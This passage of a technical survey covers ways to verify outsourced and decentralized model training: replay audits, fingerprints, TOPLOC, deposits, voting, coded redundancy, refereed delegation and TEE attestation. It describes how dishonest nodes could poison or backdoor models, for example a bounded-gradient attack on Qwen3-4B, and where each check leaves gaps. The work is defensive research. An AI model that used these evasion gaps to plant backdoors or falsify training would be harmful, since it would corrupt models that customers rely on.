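*OVIG* instead measures how far honest replays differ. Su and colleagues designed it for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves its weights only at long intervals, such as every 2,000 steps. To check an interval, the auditor starts from the weights saved at its beginning and repeats the training. The auditor then computes the gradient on the same batch at its own final weights and at the provider's, and compares the two gradients number by number. Su and colleagues compare gradients rather than weights because some common training operations, such as capping the size of an update, can shrink the difference that cheating makes to the weights.

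The auditor sorts the differences by size and checks them at 23 points, from the first percentile to the maximum. Each point has its own limit, set from honest runs on different GPUs with a safety factor of three. A cheat that changes a few numbers a lot will exceed the limits at the highest percentiles, and one that changes all of them slightly will exceed those in the middle. The auditor does the same for the differences relative to the size of each number.

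Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of the batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in FP16 instead of the agreed FP32, and altering the input. The audit detected all four. The average differences ranged from 700 to 2.4 million times the limit.

Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the limits and stays within them. The attacker alters each honest gradient slightly to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. This changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions by Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, when there was no check, and none when the gradient limits were applied. They then replaced the gradient limits with a limit on the distance between the weights, as in Proof-of-Learning. The attack failed when the auditor checked single steps, but it succeeded 31% of the time with intervals of 400 steps and every time with intervals of 2,000.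 Even when training is honest, the weights differ more after a longer interval, so the limit has to be looser, which gives the attacker more room.

These results are encouraging, but the attacker could choose only how hard to push in a fixed direction. A stronger attacker would also look for a direction that hardly affects the gradient on ordinary batches. An attacker who poisons the model to misread only scans with a certain mark might find such a direction.

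**False rejections.** Before Su and colleagues applied the safety factor, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed the check. With the safety factor, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits measured on a mathematics dataset to a general one. Switching between three GPU models caused no false rejections.

However, at a false-alarm rate of 0.433% per replay, 300 replays would produce at least one false alarm for 73% of honest nodes, and at 0.1% they would do so for 26%. A coordinator should therefore repeat a failed replay on another machine before punishing the node. It should also check how far the result exceeds the limit, because the shortcuts in these tests exceeded it by factors of hundreds or more, while an honest result that fails will probably exceed it only slightly.

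Su and colleagues estimated that auditing a fine-tuning run of a million steps would add 14.3% to the computation if five auditors all replayed the same 5% of the intervals. Saving weights every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut the provider's storage from about 100 terabytes to about 50 gigabytes. The run trained only 25 million of the model's four billion parameters, and training all of them would raise the 50 gigabytes to about 8 terabytes.

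Long intervals make cheating harder to find when the fake steps are concentrated in a few of them. The million steps form 500 intervals, of which the auditors replay 25. If a provider fakes 10,000 steps and spreads them evenly, every interval the auditors replay will contain some, but if it packs them into five intervals, the auditors will miss all five about 77% of the time. Replaying 50,000 individually drawn steps would take the same amount of computation and would almost certainly find a fake in both cases, but the provider would need to save its weights at every step.

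Long intervals are also hard to replay in data-parallel training, because the weights at each step depend on the gradients from all the nodes. To replay 2,000 steps of one node in the running example, the auditor would have to redo the other 99 nodes' work or have a record of their combined updates, so it is easier to replay single tasks.

Su and colleagues do not try to protect the customer's data during an audit, and they assume that most auditors are honest. They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, meaning the running averages of past gradients that many training methods use to calculate each update. Their overhead estimate is based on a simpler method that keeps no such averages, so a typical run would have more to store and check.

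### Fingerprinting every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way for outsiders with little computing power to check a training run. Software on the trainer's machines records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with hashes of the training data, and replays a random 1% of the steps on the spot. The outsider only has to read the record, which also shows whether a given text was in the declared training data.

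The fingerprint, or *sketch*, combines the weights in fixed random proportions. If a row of a weight matrix is (3, 5) and the proportions are 0.6 and 0.8, the sketch is 0.6·3 + 0.8·5 = 5.8. Changing only one weight changes the sketch, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 5.8 has to change both, for instance to (7, 2). With more combinations, a hidden change has to alter more weights in the row. The sketch after one step must match the sketch before the next, which makes it hard to add an unrecorded update between steps.

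The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. Replaying 1% of steps would give a 95% chance of detecting a trainer that falsified 300 steps. When Liu and Sharma added, removed or swapped training text, detection was nearly certain at the amounts earlier studies had found were enough to poison a model.

Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker. A replay compares the optimizer's state in full, but it checks the weights only through the sketch and one weight chosen at random. If a cheat edits the weights directly, leaves the optimizer's state alone and evades the sketch, only that one weight can expose the edit. If the edit changes 1,000 of two billion weights, the chance of catching it is one in 200 million per step. Liu and Sharma tried to construct harmful edits of this kind on a model with 100 million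 parameters, and the sketch revealed every one they report. So the attack may be difficult in practice, though the proof doesn't rule it out.

The system also depends on a small program that signs the record. The program runs in obfuscated form on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer owns the machine and can study the program indefinitely. Liu and Sharma built the system for a public leaderboard of research models, where it may be good enough. Rival states would need something stronger, such as the cryptographic proofs that Liu and Sharma mention as a slower alternative.

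### Checking generated text

Some nodes in a training run generate text instead of computing gradients. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to set problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters this way. Anyone could contribute a machine to write answers, the step that took most of the computing power, while trusted machines updated the weights. A contributor could save money by using a smaller model, so the trusted side needed to check which model had written each answer.

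They used TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had designed for this kind of problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, its last layer produces a list of activations, 4,096 of them in one of the models tested. Every 32 tokens, the node records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least.

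The node encodes the 128 values and their positions as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, much as a slope and an intercept describe the line through two points. Sending the polynomial takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations.

The checker runs the declared model over the finished text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives at the same positions. It accepts the text if the exponents differ at no more than 38 of the 128 positions and the remaining digits are close. In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest nodes with different GPUs and software differed at no more than 28 positions. At least 67 positions differed when a node secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it used another model.

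Checking can be up to 100 times faster than writing, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once, while the node has to finish each token before it starts the next. If the tasks in the running example were all to write text, the coordinator could check all 1,000,000 in about the time it takes to do 10,000, instead of sampling them. Creating the fingerprints slowed the nodes in Jaghouar and colleagues' run by only about 1%.

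A node can fool TOPLOC by generating text with a small model and then running the large model over it once, which yields a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probability the large model assigns to each token, since text from a small model contains too many unlikely tokens. To stop nodes from cutting answers short, they require each answer to end at the maximum length or at a point where the model assigns at least a 10% probability to stopping. They also assign problems with a fixed formula so that nodes cannot pick easy ones.

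Some cheating would still go undetected. Ong and colleagues say that slight changes to the model or the prompt are much harder to detect, and that the margin is small when a node computes in an 8-bit format. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe don't stop a node from generating several honest answers to a problem and choosing which one to submit. Nodes also report the scores, and these checks only require the scores to lie within set bounds. The trusted side could catch false scores by scoring the answers again, which is easy for mathematics problems.

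### Deposits

An audit deters cheating only if a node that gets caught loses something. Suppose a node earns a reward R for work that costs it K to do honestly. Cheating saves it C, and the auditor detects the cheating with probability p. A node that fails the audit loses its reward and a deposit D paid in advance.

- An honest node earns R − K.
- A cheating node earns, on average, (1 − p)·R − p·D − (K − C).

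Honesty pays better if p·(R + D) is greater than C, which means that

D > C/p − R

Suppose each task in the running example costs a node 10 cents and pays 12 cents. If the coordinator pays for every task separately and replays 3% of them, the deposit has to exceed 0.10/0.03 − 0.12, or $3.21, which is the pay for about 27 tasks. If the coordinator replays 1%, the minimum deposit rises to $9.88.

If the coordinator pays the whole $1,200 at the end of the run instead, it needs no deposit against free-riders. A node that fakes 100 of its 10,000 tasks saves $10 and has a 95% chance of losing the entire $1,200. In theory, one replay per node is enough. A node that fakes a fraction f of its tasks saves f·$1,000, and a single replay catches it with probability f, so the savings divided by the chance of detection, C/p, is always $1,000, which is less than the reward. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments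 with small image models in which the reward was twice the cost of training and cheats paid no penalty. Honest training was still the most profitable choice, even when each of five verifiers checked only one of 1,000 stages. But volunteers who come and go may not want to wait until the end of a run for their money, and deposits let the coordinator pay them sooner.

Su and colleagues estimated the deposit for their fine-tuning run. It falls roughly in proportion as the auditors replay more.

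| Share of intervals replayed | Extra computation | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

Their formula also covers nodes that gain more from cheating than the work they save. If a successful attack is worth V to the node, the deposit must exceed (C + (1 − p)·V)/p − R, ignoring false rejections. Suppose planting a flaw in the model is worth $10,000 to a poisoner, and the coordinator replays 300 of the node's tasks and pays at the end. If the attack takes 100 false tasks, the $1,200 reward is enough to deter it. If it takes only one, the deposit must exceed $322,000.

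Few honest nodes would accept that, because with a 0.5% chance of a false rejection they would lose about $1,600 on average, more than they earn. Deposits can make free-riding unprofitable, but they are a poor defence against a poisoner who needs to falsify only a few tasks, and they don't deter someone who doesn't mind losing the money.

### Paying the auditors

The customer usually pays for the audits. Forfeited deposits can cover the auditors' fees, but if deposits deter cheating, few will be forfeited.

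Auditors also have a reason to cheat. If nodes rarely cheat, an auditor can report no cheating without replaying anything and almost always be right. Once nodes realise this, cheating becomes profitable again. Economists call this the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues prove that when auditors report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs them anything, no system of payments can make honesty the best choice for both nodes and auditors.

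Their solution is to give auditors something to find by having the trainer mark some stages, 20% in their experiments, by running them with one of two alternative random seeds. The marked stages are still valid training, but only someone who replays them can tell which seed the trainer used. The trainer commits in advance to a list of these stages, and auditors earn a reward for each one they identify correctly. With only one alternative seed, an auditor could report a marked stage whenever the normal seed failed to reproduce it, without checking further.

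If 20% of the stages are marked, the reward for finding a marked stage has to be at least 11 times the cost of replaying a stage. With that minimum reward, an auditor earns on average the cost of 2.2 replays for each stage it checks and spends the cost of about 1.2, because marked stages need a second replay. In the running example, the coordinator would pay as much for the 30,000 replays as for 66,000 tasks, which is 6.6% of the original work instead of 3%. Disguising a fake as a marked stage also halves the chance that a replay exposes it, because an auditor who has ruled out two of the seeds will assume the stage used the third.

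In data parallelism, a coordinator can test auditors more simply by adding deliberately false results to the tasks it sends them and dismissing any auditor who approves one. Zhao and colleagues avoid planting false stages because later stages would build on them, but a coordinator in data parallelism can leave its false results out of the average, so they never reach the model.

Neither method stops a node from bribing an auditor with part of what it saves by cheating, a problem Zhao and colleagues leave for future work. The coordinator can make bribery harder by assigning auditors at random after the node has committed to its results, and by replaying a few of the auditors' tasks itself.

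## Giving the same task to several nodes

A coordinator that has no spare machines for replays can give the same task to several nodes and compare what they return. This only works if results from honest nodes match, so either the nodes use a library such as RepOps, which fixes the order of additions, or the coordinator accepts results that agree within a tolerance.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to accept the result that most of the nodes return. Engineers have long used it to get reliable answers from unreliable parts. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) traces it to John von Neumann's work on circuits in the 1950s.

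Suppose s nodes are dishonest and work together, and the coordinator doesn't know which they are. The number of copies of each task determines what it can learn:

- With s copies, all the nodes that have the task may be dishonest. They can return the same false result, and the coordinator sees nothing wrong.
- With s + 1 copies, at least one honest node has the task, so a false result always causes a disagreement. The coordinator still can't tell who is right.
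- With 2s copies, s honest nodes may return 10 while s dishonest ones return 7. The coordinator would see exactly the same thing if 7 were correct and the other half were lying.
- With 2s + 1 copies, the honest nodes are always in the majority.

Five dishonest nodes therefore require 11 copies of each task, which turns the 1,000,000 tasks of the running example into 11,000,000. Chen and colleagues proved that, with s dishonest nodes, any method that always recovers the correct sum of the gradients from the nodes' messages alone needs an average of at least 2s + 1 copies, however the nodes encode their messages.

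That guarantee covers the worst case, in which all five dishonest nodes receive the same task. If the coordinator assigns tasks at random, this almost never happens, and far fewer copies will do. When 5% of a large pool of nodes are dishonest, the chance that a random group of three has a dishonest majority is

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

With exactly five dishonest nodes among 100, the chance is slightly lower, at 0.6%. The table shows the effect of larger groups, assuming the coordinator draws new groups for every task and the five cheat whenever they have a majority in a group.

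| Copies of each task | Extra tasks | Chance of a dishonest majority | Expected false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5% | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,000,000 | 0.6% | 5,900 |
| 5 | 4,000,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 7 | 6,000,000 | 0.004% | 40 |
| 11 | 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

A dishonest node that acts alone will soon lose a vote, because both of its partners are honest 92% of the time. Nodes that work together are harder to catch, because they can tell each other which examples they have received, cheat only when two of them have the same task, and work honestly the rest of the time. In groups of three they could pass off about 5,900 false results without ever losing a vote. A few replays would probably expose them, though. If the coordinator replayed 1,000 tasks picked at random, it would find about six false results.

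A free-rider could also wait for an honest node's result and send a copy. To prevent this, each node has to commit to its result before any node reveals one, and the commitment has to include the node's name so that no other node can copy it.

### Coded redundancy

A node that computes several gradients can combine them into one message no longer than a single gradient. Chen and colleagues designed a way to do this that still lets the coordinator find and remove false messages. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to data so that a receiver can repair damage.

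They illustrate it with four nodes, one of them dishonest, and four gradients, g1 to g4. Each node computes three of the gradients. One suitable set of messages is:

- Node 1 sends g2 + 2·g3 + 3·g4.
- Node 2 sends −g1 + g3 + 2·g4.
- Node 3 sends −2·g1 − g2 + g4.
- Node 4 sends −3·g1 − 2·g2 − g3.

Each message is smaller than the one before it by g1 + g2 + g3 + g4, the sum the coordinator needs. If the gradients are 4, 1, 2 and 3, the messages are 14, 4, −6 and −16, falling by 10 each time. The coordinator can work out the sum from any two messages. For example, the messages from nodes 1 and 4 are three steps apart and differ by 30, so the sum is 30 / 3 = 10.

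Now suppose node 3 sends 0 instead of −6. The three pairs that leave out node 3 still give 10, but the three that include it give 7, 4 and 16. The coordinator accepts 10 and knows node 3 sent a false message. With many nodes there are too many combinations to try, so Chen and colleagues developed a faster method for locating the false messages.

The code shortens the messages, but the nodes still compute every gradient three times. In a test with 45 nodes, five of them dishonest, computing the gradients for an image classifier took 23.1 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 seconds in ordinary training. A full step took only about two and a half times as long (75 seconds instead of 30), because the nodes spent much of each step sending data. Where computation takes up most of each step, the slowdown would be closer to elevenfold.

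Exact recovery has not spread because it requires very high redundancy. *DRACO* dates from 2018, and *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) still names this as the method's main drawback. Newer designs recover only an approximate sum, which needs modest redundancy. Research on codes has continued, and *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) combines a cyclic code with compression so that nodes send less data.

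### Voting in small groups

An early compromise, *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019), divides the nodes at random into groups of r and gives every node in a group the same task. The coordinator takes the majority result of each group, then combines these results by robust aggregation, a rule that limits how far a minority of wrong results can move the outcome.

If the share of dishonest nodes is small enough, the expected number of false group results falls exponentially as r grows, while the total number of group results falls only as 1/r. In the running example, with groups of three, an average of 0.6% of the results reaching the aggregation rule would be false, instead of 5%. In tests on image classifiers under strong attacks, voting before robust aggregation raised accuracy by up to almost 40% compared with robust aggregation alone.

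Rajput and colleagues keep the same groups throughout training, so the outcome depends on a single draw. With five dishonest nodes among 100, there is an 81% chance that no two of them share a group of three, in which case no false result wins a vote. Otherwise, at least one group can return false results at every step, and a poisoner can use that small but steady influence. Drawing new groups at each step would spread the risk more evenly.

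### Extra copies only when needed

Giving every task to eleven nodes is wasteful if the nodes rarely cheat. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) gives each task to s + 1 nodes, enough to detect a false result when up to s nodes are dishonest. It gives the task to s more nodes only if the results differ. The coordinator then uses the majority result to identify the nodes that returned false results, and removes them. With five dishonest nodes this can happen in at most five steps, so nearly the whole run needs six copies or fewer of each task.

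The coordinator can save much more by checking only some steps, which it picks at random once the results have arrived. If it checks a share q of the steps and a node falsifies a share p of its tasks, the chance that the node is still undiscovered after t steps is at most

(1 − q·p)^t

In the running example, a careful node falsifies 1% of its tasks. If the coordinator checks 300 steps, or 3% of them, the node escapes detection about 5% of the time, the same as when an auditor replays 300 of its tasks. At each checked step, the coordinator gives each of the 100 tasks to five more nodes, which adds 150,000 tasks in total, or 15% of the original work. Replays added only 3% because an auditor's result can be trusted, whereas the coordinator needs five extra nodes to be certain that at least one of the six is honest.

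Gupta and Vaidya's measure of efficiency understates the scheme's extra computation. It is the share of computed gradients that training uses in each step, averaged over all steps. In this example it is at least 97%, even if every check needs all 11 copies. But ten extra copies of each task in 300 steps would add 300,000 tasks, so training would use only 77% of the gradients computed over the whole run.

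A coordinator that accepts a small risk needs only one extra copy per check. Of the 99 other nodes, at least 95 are honest, so a randomly chosen partner would expose a false result about 96% of the time. This adds 30,000 tasks, the same number as replaying, plus a few more to settle each disagreement.

The coordinator can also settle disagreements by doing a little of the work itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with s dishonest nodes, s + u copies are enough if the coordinator recomputes up to s/u gradients, rounded down. With five dishonest nodes, six copies may require five recomputations, seven copies two, and eight copies one. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) extends this to tasks whose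 results the coordinator needs individually and not just as a sum. Each recomputation exposes at least one dishonest node, so a coordinator that expels exposed nodes would need at most five recomputations in the whole run if five nodes were dishonest.

Hofmeister and colleagues also found a way to locate the gradient to recompute without collecting every gradient. Suppose two nodes have each computed the same eight gradients, and their totals differ. The coordinator asks both for the sum of the first four. If those sums match, the nodes disagree about the last four. The coordinator then asks for the sum of two of those four, and after one more question it has found a single gradient on which the nodes differ. Recomputing that gradient identifies at least one node that lied.

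### Refereed delegation

The same kind of search works over the steps of a training run. A client gives the whole job to two trainers, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out which one is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs in 2013. Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in Verde, the protocol they wrote RepOps for.

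Suppose the job has 10,000 steps, and the trainers agree on the starting weights but send different hashes of the final state (the weights and the optimizer's state). In the 2013 method, the referee asks both for the hash of their state after step 5,000. If the hashes match, the trainers first differed after that step, so the referee asks about step 7,500. If the hashes differ, it asks about step 2,500. Each round halves the range of steps left to search, so 14 rounds are enough to find the first step on which the trainers differ, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000.

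Verde uses fewer rounds and more hashes per round, since a hash is only 32 bytes. With 100 checkpoints, the trainers save their state every 100 steps and send all the hashes at once. The referee finds the first interval that ends in different hashes. The trainers then rerun those 100 steps, hashing every step, and the second list of hashes shows the step where they diverged.

The referee could now repeat that one step, but it may not have enough memory, so Verde continues the search inside the step. For each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, a trainer records the type of operation, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of the trainer's state is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so the trainer cannot change them between the two searches.

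The referee compares the records in order and stops at the first difference. There are three possibilities:

1. **The operations or their connections differ.** The referee compares them with the model the client specified.
2. **The inputs differ.** If the input is a weight, the honest trainer can prove with a few hashes that it belongs to the state both trainers agreed on. If it comes from an earlier operation, the referee looks at that operation's output, about which the trainers have already agreed.
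3. **The inputs match but the outputs differ.** The referee carries out this single operation itself.

Even the largest operation in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

### What Verde costs

The searches take little compute. With 100 checkpoints, each trainer repeats less than 1.1% of the job in a dispute, but has to store a few terabytes for a model with eight billion parameters. With 20, it repeats up to 6% and stores a few hundred gigabytes. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of such a model takes about 15 seconds, so hashing 100 checkpoints would take 25 minutes, while hashing all 10,000 steps would take nearly two days.

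Most of the extra computation comes from doing the work twice and making the results identical. RepOps, the library that makes them identical, adds 67% for the one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, so training it on two nodes takes about 3.3 times as much computation as ordinary FP32 training. A majority vote among three nodes using RepOps would take five times as much as ordinary training.

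A referee also needs only one honest trainer, while a vote needs an honest majority. In the running example, two randomly chosen nodes are both dishonest 0.2% of the time. Giving every task to a pair and settling disagreements with a referee would let through about 2,000 false results, a third as many as votes among three, with half as many extra tasks. To rule out false results, the coordinator would need six copies of each task, instead of the 11 a vote would take.

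In data parallelism, the coordinator already has the weights at the start of each step, so in a dispute about one task it can go straight to the search over operations. If it can replay the whole task, it doesn't need that search either. Verde is most useful when the referee has much less computing power than the trainers, as a customer with a laptop would.

Arun and colleagues also suggest using a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as the referee, but this is not yet practical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that Verde's referee must hold the whole program and carry out large matrix multiplications, which makes it a poor fit for smart contracts. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Ethereum, the blockchain they have in mind, has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

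### Disputes with a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids the slowdown from RepOps by letting results differ slightly. It sets limits by measuring beforehand how much each operation's output varies between GPUs. If a challenger reruns a job and gets a result outside the limits, the two sides narrow the dispute down to the first operation that exceeds its own limit. Nodes can use their normal kernels, and the method added only 0.3% to the running time of the language model Qwen3-8B.

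Once the search has found the disputed operation, the referee still has to decide whether the results differ only because of rounding. It can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause in that operation and accept anything below it. But this bound is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences, and attackers who stayed within it changed the model's answer in up to 2.4% of attempts. None succeeded when the limits were based on the measured differences. To apply these tighter limits, however, Yao and colleagues have a committee rerun the operation and vote, which again requires an honest majority, though only for that one small operation.

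They tested the method on finished models, not on training. In training, the challenger would have to restart each step or short interval from the trainer's recorded weights, because the states of two honest nodes drift apart.

Refereed delegation checks whether a trainer ran the declared program, not whether the resulting model is any good. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing parties, one of them honest, to decide which of two models makes fewer errors. Suppose the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer takes an expensive experiment. The parties report the answers for a sample of proteins. If they disagree on any, the client tests one disputed answer by experiment and from then on believes the party that was right. The work is theoretical so far. Its most precise version, which can tell apart two models with almost equally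 few errors, may require an impractical amount of computation from the parties.

### When the copies fail together

All these methods assume that some of the nodes with the same task are honest and independent. If every trainer in a Verde dispute is dishonest, the referee can expose all but one of them, but it accepts the last one's false result. If the trainers all return the same false result, there is no dispute.

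Random assignment makes that unlikely only while dishonest nodes are few. In an open network, one owner can easily register many nodes, because a free-rider that computes nothing doesn't need a GPU for each one. Suppose the owner of the five dishonest nodes adds 100 more, so that 105 of 200 are dishonest. The chance that both nodes in a random pair are dishonest rises from 0.2% to 27%, and groups of three have a dishonest majority 54% of the time. Requiring a deposit for every node makes this more expensive, as does giving the copies of a task to nodes that the coordinator knows have different owners.

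Honest nodes can also fail together. Arun and colleagues warn that if trainers rent machines in the same data centre, one fault or intruder could affect them all. Defective chips are less of a problem, because two of them are unlikely to make the same error at the same time. Software bugs are a greater concern, especially since methods that compare hashes require every node to run the same library. A bug in that library would give every node the same wrong result, so the comparison would not detect the error.

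Copying a task also means copying its data, so replication, like replay, can't be used when the data are private. In a pipeline, other nodes can receive copies of the activations, but Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that duplicating all the work would halve the training speed.

### Comparing copies to find backdoors

The methods so far compare results that should be identical or nearly identical. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models that even honest servers train with different random seeds and data orders. The aim is to help a customer with little computing power detect whether a cloud provider is planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain mark in the input.

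One server trains the model and returns the weights after every sub-run, such as 2,000 steps. For some randomly chosen sub-runs, the customer sends the same starting weights to several other providers and has them repeat the training. To measure how differently each pair of resulting models behaves, the customer hides various parts of test images and records how this changes each model's answers. Honestly trained models respond to much the same parts, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. A model that has also learned a backdoor lies outside that cluster.

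Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious. In a smaller test on a language model that sorts news articles, it classified all five servers correctly.

Attackers who knew about the check failed to evade it. One lowered the learning rate to keep its weights close to their starting point. This would have defeated a comparison of weights, but the comparison of behaviour still detected the attack. Another trained its backdoored model to imitate an honest one on partly hidden images, which made the two models more similar, but not enough to pass the check.

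Catching a brief attack this way takes a lot of extra computation. One of the image classifiers took 45 sub-runs to train. Repeating a single sub-run on seven other servers adds 16% to the computation and has a 2% chance of catching a backdoor planted in just one sub-run. A 50% chance would require extra computation equal to three and a half times the original training. In practice, a backdoor that the attacker plants early and doesn't reinforce often fades as training continues, and the customer can make a late attack harder to time by not revealing how long training will last.

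The statistical test needs about six honest servers to be reliable, and it assumes that the malicious ones use different backdoors. If the malicious servers all return the same backdoored model, their results form a tight cluster, and when there are as many of them as honest servers, the customer may accuse the honest ones. The behaviour measure also works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no equivalent for models that generate text. A customer who can fix the seeds and the order of the data would do better to compare single training steps within a tolerance, which leaves an attacker much less room to cheat.

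## Trusted hardware and attestation

Replay and replication need a second machine to see the data and repeat some of the work. With trusted hardware, the node does the work once, in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement, called an *attestation*, about the software it loaded there.

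On servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system with its own programs. The host, the main software on the physical computer, can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its memory. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 and the B200, have a confidential mode that extends the protection to calculations on the GPU.

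### How attestation works

A hospital might want to train a model on a rented server without letting the server's owner see the hospital's scans. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's processors carry out the first three steps below. Intel's design differs mainly in the details.

1. **Measuring the software.** As the host loads the virtual machine into memory, a separate security processor on the same chip hashes each page of memory, together with its address and the hash of everything before it. The final hash, called the measurement, covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different measurement.
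2. **Signing.** The hospital sends the virtual machine a random number, and the virtual machine generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It then requests a report from the security processor. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can choose. It uses them for a hash of the random number and its public key. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.
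3. **Tracing the signature to the manufacturer.** The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip at the factory. AMD certifies this key with an intermediate key, which it certifies in turn with its root key. The hospital only needs to know the root key to check the whole chain. It can also reject reports from firmware versions with known flaws.
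4. **Adding the GPUs.** Each GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, which the hospital checks against NVIDIA's reference values. The virtual machine and the GPUs agree on keys for encrypting the traffic between them.
5. **Releasing the secrets.** The hospital compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, it encrypts the key to its scans with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.
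6. **Encrypting the links.** During training, the data stay encrypted on their way between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another, so the owner cannot read them by tapping the connections.

In data-parallel training, the coordinator could go through these steps once with each node. The software in the virtual machine could then sign every gradient with the private key from step 2, and the coordinator would only have to check the signatures.

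Attestation covers every task, including a single false one that replaying a sample would probably miss. Rounding differences between machines don't matter, because nobody compares their results. Since each chip has its own identifier, a coordinator can admit each chip only once, which stops one owner from registering many nodes without buying the hardware. Attestation also works with private data, and a server in federated learning can use a TEE to add up updates it is not allowed to read.

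### What the signature leaves open

The signature proves that a genuine chip loaded particular code but, as Asad and colleagues point out, not that the code is correct. A virtual machine with a bug or a backdoor also gets a valid signature, so the checker has to know which measurements belong to trustworthy software. If the source code is public, the checker can inspect it, build the software and calculate the measurement. But Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that some cloud providers insert a layer of their own software beneath the customer's system and have not always published its source code.

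The measurement also covers only what the host loaded at the start. If the virtual machine later reads programs from a disk or downloads them, the measured software has to check them itself.

Like other execution checks, attestation cannot show that a node's data are free of tampering. The attested software will sign a gradient computed from labels the node has changed. A defective chip can also produce a wrong result inside a TEE with a valid signature, so nodes still need checks for silent data corruption.

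Finally, the host decides when the virtual machine runs, so it can stop the training at any time. Unless the software guards against it, the host may also be able to restart the training from an earlier state and keep whichever result it prefers.

### Adding the data and the model to the record

A customer or regulator may want to know which data went into a model as well as which program trained it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records both, built with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the training data, the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished model. It puts these hashes in the part of the attestation report that the virtual machine can fill in, so the processor's signature covers them.

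Anyone with the signed report can then confirm, without seeing the model or the dataset, that the model with one hash was trained on the dataset with another. They still need someone they trust to tell them which dataset the hash stands for. Reports can also form a chain, with one covering data preparation, the next fine-tuning and a third the model's answers.

An earlier system, Laminator, did this for classifiers but ran the whole computation inside a TEE on the CPU. Language models need GPUs, and their datasets are often too large for protected memory. The data then stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could supply one version for hashing and another for training.

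To prevent this, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record when the training program reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would depend on that order. Their method instead turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, so the result is the same in any order. Suppose three records become 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. In that order, 3 times 5 is 15, which leaves 4, and 4 times 7 is 28, which leaves 6. In reverse, 7 times 5 is 35, which leaves 2, and 2 times 3 is 6. The real system uses a prime with 2,048 binary digits. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the owner cannot hand over record 8 when the program asks for record 5.

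Training GPT-2 took about 400 minutes in the test. The record-keeping added 0.014% when the dataset fitted into protected memory, and 5.61% when the program read it from disk, because hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds. These percentages don't include the slowdown from the TEE itself, since the baseline run was also in a TEE.

Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. They note that partial hashes from several nodes can be combined into one for the whole dataset, but a verifier would still have to link the nodes' reports and deal with corrupted nodes. Signing would not be a serious obstacle. Producing a report took about a second, so if each step in the running example takes a minute, a new report for every task would add less than 2% to the time.

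### Why the measured costs differ so much

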